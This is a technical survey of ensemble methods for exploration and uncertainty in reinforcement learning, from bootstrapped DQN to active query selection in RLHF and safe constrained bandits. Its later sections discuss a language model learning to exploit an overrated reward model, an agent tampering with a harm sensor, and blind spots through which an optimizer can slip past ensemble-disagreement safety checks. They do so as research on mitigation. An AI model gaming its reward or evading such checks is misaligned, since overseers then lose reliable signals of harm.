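*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced ensembles to deep reinforcement learning. Its agent has ten output heads on a shared network, each of which estimates the long-run value of every action. The agent picks one head at random at the start of each episode and follows it until the episode ends. This persistence is called deep exploration. If reaching a reward takes ten correct choices in a row between two moves, an agent that moves at random reaches it about once in 1,024 episodes. An agent that follows a head with a high estimate for that route can go straight there. On most of the Atari games tested, the bootstrapped agent learned faster and scored higher than a standard agent that explored with occasional random moves.

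Resampling the data can't make ensemble members disagree about things the data do not contain. If every reward so far was zero, every reward in a resampled dataset is also zero. Randomized prior functions, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer introduced in 2018, supply the missing disagreement.

1. Each member $j$ gets a second network $p_j$ with random weights that never change.
2. The member's prediction is $f_j(x)=g_j(x)+p_j(x)$, where $g_j$ is an ordinary trainable network.
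3. Training adjusts $g_j$ until the sum fits the data.

Suppose the prior functions of two members give the values 0.2 and −0.3 for action A, and 0.9 and −0.4 for action B. The agent has tried only A, which returned 0.6. The trainable networks learn to add 0.4 and 0.9 for A, so both members now predict 0.6. If B is unrelated to A, the trainable networks stay near zero for B, and the predictions remain close to 0.9 and −0.4. The agent will therefore try B when it follows the first member. In linear regression, a prior function is equivalent to a random starting point in ensemble sampling. The fixed random function that He and colleagues add to very wide networks is a prior function of a particular form.

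Bootstrapping instead creates disagreement about data that the agent has already seen.

1. When an observation arrives, each member draws a random weight for it, such as 0 or 2 with equal probability.
2. The member keeps this weight for all later training.
3. It fits its network to the weighted data.

If an arm has given rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1, a member that kept only the first two would estimate a mean of 1, and a member that kept only the last two would estimate 0.5. If all four rewards had been 1, the two members would agree. Bootstrapping therefore makes members disagree more when rewards are noisy, and the designer doesn't have to specify the noise level. The Gaussian noise in ensemble sampling has the same purpose, but the designer has to choose its variance.

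Prior functions alone can't represent uncertainty correctly when the agent knows much more about some actions than about others. Suppose two unrelated actions each have a prior variance of 1 and have been observed 100 times. The noise variance is 1 for the first action and 100 for the second, so the posterior variances are about 0.01 and 0.5. If the designer scales the prior functions so that the variance across ensemble members is correct for the first action, the variance for the second is about 50 times too large. If the designer scales them to match the second action instead, the variance for the first is about 50 times too small.

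Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, prove a general version of this for linear regression. Let $\gamma_i$ be the signal-to-noise ratio of an average observation in direction $i$, and $\bar\gamma$ the mean of these ratios. After $n$ observations, an ensemble that has the correct mean but uses only prior functions has an expected KL error of at least

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\frac{1+n\bar\gamma}{1+n\gamma_i},$$

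however many members it has. The bound is zero if all the ratios are equal, and about 1.29 in the example above. With bootstrapping noise that matches the true noise, the error can be zero.

In a bandit, this imbalance arises even when all actions are equally noisy, because a successful agent pulls good actions far more often than bad ones. The right scale for the prior functions also grows with the amount of data, so an agent that relied on them alone would have to keep adjusting that scale.

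### When each ingredient helps

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared ensembles with random starting weights alone, with prior functions added, and with both prior functions and bootstrapping added. On Neural Testbed problems with 100 features and 100 members per ensemble, none of the three predicted single outcomes measurably better than one network. Random starting weights alone improved joint predictions somewhat, and prior functions improved them much more. Bootstrapping gave no further improvement when the researchers tuned the settings for each problem separately, but it did help when they used the same settings for all problems.

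Bootstrapping also helped when the noise was uneven. After the researchers changed a quarter of the training labels in one class to the other class, the ensemble with both bootstrapping and prior functions made significantly better joint predictions than the one with prior functions alone. The gain was largest for training sets of intermediate size. The prior matters most when there is very little data, and little uncertainty remains when there is a lot.

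With convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, the effects of prior functions and bootstrapping depended on ensemble size. Prior functions improved joint predictions with 10 members and improved them more with 100. They also helped more when there were fewer training images. With 10 members, bootstrapping did not improve on well-tuned prior functions, and dropping half of the data for each member made both marginal and joint predictions worse. When 1% of the labels were random, bootstrapping could harm the marginal predictions of small ensembles but improved those of larger ones, and it clearly improved joint predictions.

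When the researchers corrupted a quarter of the labels in five of the ten classes, prior functions gave almost no benefit, perhaps because the small random networks were a poor prior for that problem. Bootstrapping helped even with ten members, provided each member kept 75% or 90% of the data. These findings help explain why earlier researchers disagreed about bootstrapping. A 2020 study that found it unhelpful used small ensembles and data with little noise, and measured only marginal predictions.

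In a linear bandit with four actions, two features and uneven noise, an agent that relied on random starting weights alone had by far the highest regret. Prior functions reduced regret considerably, and adding bootstrapping reduced it further. This is more direct evidence than the correlation on the Testbed, because the agents differed only in how they generated their models. But each agent drew a new model in every round, as if its ensemble had infinitely many members, so the experiment does not show how many members an agent needs or what happens when it reuses noise from earlier rounds.

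### Uncertainty without separate networks

Training 100 large networks usually takes too much compute. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) reports that practical ensembles often have ten members or fewer for this reason. The paper defines an epistemic neural network as one that takes an input $x$ and a random index $z$ and outputs $f(x,z)$. Variation in the output across values of $z$ represents uncertainty that more data could remove. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which $z$ is the member's number.

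The paper's own design, the epinet, is a small network attached to a large one. It takes the large network's internal features and a Gaussian vector $z$ as input, and adds a correction to the large network's output. Part of the epinet is a fixed prior function. Training the epinet does not change the features it receives, so a designer can attach it to a pretrained model. The agent runs the large network once per input and can then try many values of $z$ with little extra computation.

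On the ImageNet photograph dataset, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, while using fewer parameters than two of those networks. Its marginal predictions were about as good as those of the same network without the epinet. This result concerns prediction on a fixed dataset, so it supports a claim about exploration only to the extent that better joint predictions lead to lower regret.

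### Choosing what to ask human raters

Recent work applies these methods to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, raters choose between two responses from a language model, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains to produce responses with a higher predicted reward. The exploration problem is choosing which responses to show the raters, whose time is expensive.

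*Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) describes an early version, in which the agent picks one language model from an ensemble for each prompt and uses it to write both responses. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) instead represents uncertainty about the reward with an epistemic neural network. Its best agent uses double Thompson sampling, which picks responses according to the probability that they are best. This agent reached a high level of performance with far fewer comparisons than an agent that did not choose its queries actively. The language model did not change during these experiments.

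In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind train the language model as well. They use a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and attach an ensemble of 100 small heads to the reward model. Each head combines a fixed prior network with a trainable one, and they report that all the heads together add well under 5% to the number of parameters. For each batch of 64 prompts, the agent does the following:

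1. It generates 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. For each pair, every member predicts the probability that a rater would prefer the first response.
3. The agent shows the rater the pair for which these probabilities have the largest variance.
4. It updates the reward model and the language model with the raters' choices.

This variance is the term that separates joint from marginal predictions in the formula for two pulls. If all members predict a 50% chance that a rater will prefer the first response, they agree that either choice is equally likely, and asking the rater would teach the agent little. If half of them predict 90% and half 10%, the rater's answer will indicate which half is right. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the agent's lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and its highest-variance pair was "positive"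 and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the agent matched a baseline that had used 200,000, a more than tenfold reduction. The ensemble accounts for only part of this reduction. Some of it comes from updating the models as choices arrive, whereas the baseline collected all its choices before training, on responses from the original model. Some also comes from adding a small constant to the training signal, which prevents performance from collapsing. Earlier work on active exploration used a much narrower range of prompts, and Asghari and colleagues put its reductions at two- to fivefold.

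The experiments replaced human raters with a larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, which also judged the final responses. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold reduction in the number of choices needed, with a million matching the baseline's billion. This projection relies on extrapolating fitted curves to a billion choices, 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 in the main comparison.

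The experiment also scores only the quality of the final language model, not regret, so it does not penalize the agent for showing poor responses while it learns. An agent that had to serve users while learning would need a rule that also favored good responses, such as Thompson sampling.

Large savings are possible without an ensemble. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports savings of up to 20 times from fine-tuning a reward model on written feedback, while fully or nearly closing the performance gap. Putting the feedback in the reward model's prompt gave savings of up to 50 times but closed only about a third of the gap. The experiments covered two tasks and used a language model in place of the expert. The baselines differ from those of Asghari and colleagues, so the figures do not show which approach saves more.

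### Why experiments use so few members

The experiments use far smaller ensembles than the regret theorems require. For the Testbed's bandit with 1,000 actions and 50,000 rounds, the required neural ensemble size, of order $K\log T$, is about 10,800 members even with a constant of one, but the agents used at most 100. No theorem covers the language-model experiment, where the possible responses are practically unlimited and change with every prompt.

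Ensembles commonly have ten members partly because larger ones take more compute, so common practice is not evidence that ten are enough. On the Testbed, adding members to a plain deep ensemble beyond ten brought no measurable improvement, but those ten already made similar predictions. On CIFAR-10, the advantage of using prior functions was larger with 100 members than with ten. An ensemble may therefore seem large enough only because its members are too similar for more of them to help.

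How many members an agent needs also depends on how it uses them. A Thompson sampling agent can get stuck if no member favors the best action. Asghari and colleagues' agent only has to estimate a variance for each pair. If the predictions are roughly Gaussian, the typical error of that estimate is about 47% of the true variance with ten members and 14% with 100, regardless of the number of features. A hundred members are then enough to rank the pairs reasonably well, if the members' disagreement reflects real uncertainty.

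The data in the language-model experiment are also more varied than on the unit ball, where a small ensemble confines its actions to a few directions. The prompts come from a fixed list and the language model samples the candidate responses at random, so new directions keep appearing in the data whatever the ensemble predicts.

As in Sun and colleagues' experiments, the Testbed may have too few runs to reveal rare failures, since the regret curves for its largest bandit average only 20 random seeds.

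## Ensembles in agents that must explore safely

An average over 20 runs can miss a failure that happens in one run out of a hundred. If the agent sets drug doses or controls machinery, that failure may matter more than all the other runs combined.

### What a regret bound leaves out

Regret is a sum of losses, so a regret bound limits the total but not any single loss. Suppose a factory can run a machine at two speeds. Normal speed earns 1 per round. High speed earns 1.05, but in one round out of 10,000 it causes an accident that costs 1,000. High speed therefore earns about 0.95 per round on average, 0.05 less than normal speed. An agent with regret of $\sqrt{KT}$, about 1,414 in a million rounds, runs the machine at high speed about 28,000 times. Its average loss per round is 0.0014, but it has a 94% chance of causing at least one accident.

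The theorems do not guarantee even this much, since most of them assume rewards between 0 and 1 or light-tailed noise. Rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 multiplies the regret bound by about 1,000, to more than a million, although regret here cannot exceed about 50,000. The agent also can't learn about accidents from experience without causing one. There is a 90% chance that its first 1,000 rounds at high speed pass without an accident, and high speed then looks better in the data.

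Bandit theorems also assume that the agent's choices in one round don't affect which choices it faces in the next. Suppose instead that one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent can't tell which is which. Whatever the agent does, its expected regret is about $T/2$ or more in one of the two possible environments. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) notes that such traps make regret bounds impossible for environments in general.

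### Thompson sampling under a constraint

Constrained bandits track safety separately from reward. Each action $x$ has an unknown mean cost $\langle x,\mu^*\rangle$, which must not exceed a known limit $C$ in any round. After each action, the agent observes a noisy reward and a noisy cost. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, measure violations by

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\left(0,\;\langle X_t,\mu^*\rangle-C\right).$$

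Safe rounds add zero to this sum, so they cannot offset violations. Nine rounds at 0.5 below the limit and one round at 4 above it would satisfy a limit on the total cost, but the total violation is still 4. Their definition of regret works the same way, so beating the best safe action by breaking the limit does not reduce the agent's regret.

*Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) gives an earlier algorithm that samples only the reward. In each round, the agent does the following.

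1. It estimates $\theta^*$ and $\mu^*$ by ridge regression.
2. It draws a reward parameter $\tilde\theta$ from a widened distribution around its estimate.
3. It finds the actions that satisfy $\langle x,\hat\mu\rangle+\beta\|x\|_{V^{-1}}\le C$, where $\beta$ is the radius of a confidence region for $\mu^*$.
4. It takes the action among these that has the highest reward under $\tilde\theta$.

With high probability, the confidence region contains $\mu^*$ in every round, and then every action the agent takes is safe. For example, suppose the action is a dose between 0 and 1 whose true cost equals the dose, with $C=0.5$, $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=2$. Before any data arrive, the test allows doses up to 0.25. Once $V$ reaches 400 and the estimated cost is accurate, it allows doses up to about 0.45.

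The best safe dose, 0.5, still fails the test, which complicates the usual argument about optimism. A scaled-down version of the best action passes, but its reward under a sampled parameter must exceed its true reward by enough to offset the scaling. Moradipari and colleagues therefore enlarge the perturbations by a factor of $1+2LS/C$, where $L$ and $S$ bound the lengths of the action and parameter vectors and $C$ is the safety limit. If $L$ and $S$ are both 1, the factor is 5 for a limit of 0.5 and 21 for a limit of 0.1. Regret remains of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, as without the constraint. The proof requires a convex action set that includes the zero action, which is safe because its constraint value is zero. In simulations with four features and 10,000 rounds, the agent's regret was of the same order as that of an agent that knew the true safe set.

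Gangrade and Saligrama sample the constraints too, which makes the best action easier to compute. They add a random vector to the reward estimate and subtract the same vector, scaled the same way, from every constraint estimate. A draw that makes the best action look more rewarding then also makes it look safer. With five constraints and independent noise, six draws would all have to be favorable. If each were favorable 16% of the time, this would happen about once in 60,000 rounds.

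An action at the limit under one sampled cost has roughly an even chance of exceeding the true limit, so satisfying a sampled constraint does not make an action safe. In the version with no violations, the agent therefore moves its chosen action toward a known safe action until the action passes a confidence test like the one in step 3. The next table compares the three versions, leaving out logarithms and terms that hardly grow with $T$. $\Delta_0$ is the reward gap of a safe action and $\Gamma_0$ is that action's margin below the limit.

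| Version | What must hold | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move toward a safe action | The agent knows an action with a positive margin | $(1+\Delta_0/\Gamma_0)\,d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | 0 |
| Force some exploration, less and less often | Some action has a positive margin | The same, for the most favorable such action | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ |
| Draw many samples and use the most optimistic | Some action meets the limit | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ |

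If the known safe action earns 0.5 less than the best action and lies 0.1 below the limit, the factor in the first row is 6. The violation bounds in the other two rows have the same weakness as a regret bound. With four features and 10,000 rounds, $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ is 800, which would allow 800 rounds that each exceed the limit by 1.

### When the posterior is too narrow

Gangrade and Saligrama stress that the guarantee of no violations holds whatever sampling noise the agent uses, because safety comes from the confidence test. A poor sampler can increase regret, but it cannot make the agent unsafe as long as the confidence radius is valid.

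Theory gives that radius for a linear bandit but not for an ordinary neural network, so a designer may use the spread of an approximate posterior instead. Suppose the agent approves an action if its estimated cost plus 2.5 standard deviations is within the limit. Under the exact posterior, an action that barely passes has a 0.6% chance of exceeding the limit. If the approximation's standard deviation is 0.3 times the correct one, as it was for the narrowed Gaussian in the earlier simulation, that chance is 23%. Borderline actions are common because the action with the highest linear reward usually lies on the edge of the approved set.

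An agent explores too little if its posterior over rewards is too narrow, and approves too many actions as safe if its posterior over costs is too narrow. The designer should set the two widths separately, because widening them has opposite effects on exploration.

### Acting only where the members agree

A common design uses an ensemble to decide when to be careful. The agent takes its chosen action if the members' predictions are close together, and otherwise takes a default action or asks a person. Under a stricter rule, the agent evaluates each action by the highest cost that any member predicts.

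We can calculate how often the stricter rule fails if the members are exact posterior draws and the prior is correct. For an action chosen without consulting the ensemble, the true cost then behaves like one more draw from the same distribution, so it is the largest of the $m+1$ values with probability $1/(m+1)$. Ten members therefore all underestimate the cost in 9% of cases, and 99 members do so in 1%. The rate is higher if the agent looks for actions with low predicted costs, because these include the actions whose costs the ensemble underestimates.

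The design also has a blind spot, which follows from the lower bound of Janz and colleagues. In their example on the unit ball, all members stay in the span $U$ of their starting points. For any action $x$ orthogonal to $U$,

$$\langle x,\tilde\theta_t^j\rangle=0\quad\text{for every member } j.$$

All members predict zero, so their disagreement is zero. But the agent has no data about $x$, and $\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ still has its initial value of $1/\sqrt\lambda$.

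Suppose an ensemble predicts costs from three features, with $\lambda=1$ and noise of variance one. Its two members start at $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. After 99 trials of the action $(1,0,0)$, the posterior standard deviation of its cost is 0.1, and the members' predictions typically differ by about that much. For the untried action $(0,0,1)$, the posterior standard deviation is 1, but both members predict zero. A rule that approves an action only if the spread is below 0.05 would therefore always approve the untried action, although it would usually reject the one tried 99 times.

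An agent that always plays the best action for one of these members would never propose $(0,0,1)$. The blind spot matters when the ensemble screens proposals from another source, such as a user, a planner or a separately trained policy.

A small ensemble keeps its blind spot even when the data are varied. The differences of the $m$ members from their average span at most $m-1$ dimensions, whatever actions the agent has played, and the members agree exactly on any action orthogonal to all of these differences. If ten members share a network and differ only in a linear last layer with 64 features, they cannot disagree in at least 55 dimensions. A random proposal rarely lies entirely within those dimensions, but an optimizer that favors high predicted reward and penalizes disagreement tends to move toward them, because the penalty there is zero.

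The problem shrinks slowly as members are added beyond the number of dimensions. If the $m$ members are independent Gaussian draws in $d$ dimensions, their spread in the worst direction is about $1-\sqrt{d/m}$ of the posterior's, by a standard result on random matrices. The next table applies this to 100 features and the rule of 2.5 standard deviations. It covers borderline actions in the worst direction, where an optimizer might find them, rather than typical actions.

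| Members | Spread, as a share of the posterior's | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 50% |
| 200 | 29% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1.2% |
| Exact posterior | 100% | 0.6% |

With twice as many members as features, the ensemble can therefore be as overconfident in its worst direction as the narrowed Gaussian is everywhere.

### Errors that all members share

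More members do not help when all of them make the same mistake. Suppose each member's error has a shared part with standard deviation $\sigma_s$ and an independent part with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. The error of the ensemble's average then has variance

$$\sigma_s^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{m},$$

but the members' disagreement reflects only $\sigma_e$. If $\sigma_s=0.5$ and $\sigma_e=0.1$, the typical error is 0.51 with one member and 0.50 with a thousand, while the spread suggests an error of 0.1. Shared errors can come from wrong labels, a missing feature or a common pretrained network. Prior functions make members disagree where data are missing, but not where all members have learned from the same wrong data.

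Both kinds of error appeared in early work on reward models for language models. A language model trained against a reward model can learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) scored each response by the lowest prediction in an ensemble, or by the average prediction minus a penalty for disagreement. Both rules reduced the problem. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because all the members sometimes overrated the same responses. It also found that ensembles generalized better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

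In the 2026 experiment by Asghari and colleagues, the agent instead used disagreement among ensemble members to decide what to ask a rater. This works for errors on which the members differ. If all of them overrate a response by the same amount, the error produces no disagreement, so the agent has no reason to ask about it.

### Bounding harm with the posterior

Some proposals use the posterior to bound the probability of harm directly. Cohen and Hutter describe an idealized agent with a mentor, a human or trusted policy that can choose actions on the agent's behalf. The agent has a posterior over a countable set of world-models, and in each round it does the following.

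1. It takes the most probable world-models until they cover a share $b$ of the posterior.
2. It finds the policy whose worst-case value across these models is highest.
3. It draws a world-model and a model of the mentor from the posterior. If the mentor would do better in that draw by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.
4. Otherwise, the agent follows its own policy.

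The theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. The designers need not be able to define $E$, though recognizing it must not take more computation than the agent's class of models allows. Let $M_E$ be a world-model that matches the true one until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever after. If its prior weight is $w_E$, the probability that the agent itself ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

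$$\frac{1-b}{w_E}.$$

The proof works because $M_E$ and the true model make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so the data cannot distinguish them before then. As long as $M_E$ is among the models the agent considers, any policy that leads straight to $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another policy or defers to the mentor. If $w_E$ is one in a million, keeping the probability below 1% requires $b=0.99999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor choose every action at first, which would raise the weight of the true model before the agent takes over.

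If an approximate posterior always gives $M_E$ at least $1/r$ of its exact weight, the same proof works with the bound multiplied by $r$. The kind of reweighting in Phan and colleagues' Theorem 1, with an error of 0.01, would therefore raise the bound by only about 1%, even though it makes regret linear. But if the approximation leaves out $M_E$, the guarantee is lost. When the exact weight of $M_E$ is one in a million, omitting it causes an error of only about 0.000001 in $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t,\Pi_t)$, and no data seen before the accident can restore the model. Even a bound on the divergence of order 2 is not enough, because with $\epsilon=0.5$ it lets a weight of one in a million fall to about one in a trillion.

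An ensemble of 100 posterior draws would have about a 0.01% chance of including a model of that weight. It would need about 4.6 million members to have a 99% chance. A smaller ensemble might still be safe if some other member predicted disaster from the same action, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a related method to screen individual actions. The method ranks theories of the world by posterior weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a share $a$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It blocks an action if any kept theory gives that action too high a probability of harm. If $a$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the highest harm probability among the kept theories is never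 below the true one. As in Liu and Li's result on wrong priors, the proof relies on the true theory's posterior weight being unlikely to fall far below its prior weight.

They tested the rule on a bandit with ten arms and ten binary features, in which a reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode. There were 1,024 possible reward vectors, all equally likely at first, so $\delta=5\%$ requires $a$ to be below about one in 20,000. When $a$ was very small, the rule rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. When $a$ was close to 1, the rule rejected few actions and explosions were frequent.

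Limiting the risk of each action is also not enough if the agent acts many times. With a limit of 10% per action, explosions were common even when the rule used the true probabilities. An agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of an explosion. Keeping the total risk below 1% over those 25 actions would require a limit of about 0.04% per action.

With only 1,024 vectors, the agent can compute its posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error as an open problem and note that finding the set of credible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. The bound can fail if the approximation gives the true theory too little weight, or gives harmless theories so much weight that the true one falls below the cutoff. Ten draws from the initial distribution would include the true vector only about 1% of the time.

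Some dangerous errors can't be detected from the data. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when a sensor records harm. The two make the same predictions until the sensor fails or someone tampers with it. For small enough $a$, the exact method very probably keeps both theories until then, so the agent can treat tampering as harmful. If every member of an ensemble had learned the second theory, they would all predict that tampering is harmless.

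### Can safe sets and experts cover the gap?

An agent can use a check based on the design matrix as well as ensemble disagreement. In the example with three features, $\|x\|_{V^{-1}}$ is 1 for the untried action and 0.1 for the one with 99 trials, so the check would catch the blind spot. With a last layer of 64 features, the check needs only a 64 × 64 matrix. But it relies on the network's features being fixed and adequate. If the network gives a dangerous input the same features as a familiar one, the two look equally well tested.

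The value of expert queries depends on what triggers them. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses its posterior to decide when to ask, so a missing model can also prevent it from asking. The probability of deferring goes to zero over time, and the agent must eventually rely on its own models. Cohen and Hutter also warn that an overseer who only watches may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one the overseer would never take. Their mentor therefore chooses actions instead of judging the agent's.

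Random checks do not depend on the ensemble. If an expert reviews 1% of actions before the agent takes them, an average of 99 harmful actions get through before the expert sees one. This can be acceptable for small harms that recur, but not for an accident that can happen only once. To prevent such an accident, the agent has to refuse or hand over every action outside a set whose safety does not depend on the ensemble. It then gives up some reward, and in the constrained bandit the regret bound grows as the known safe action's margin shrinks.
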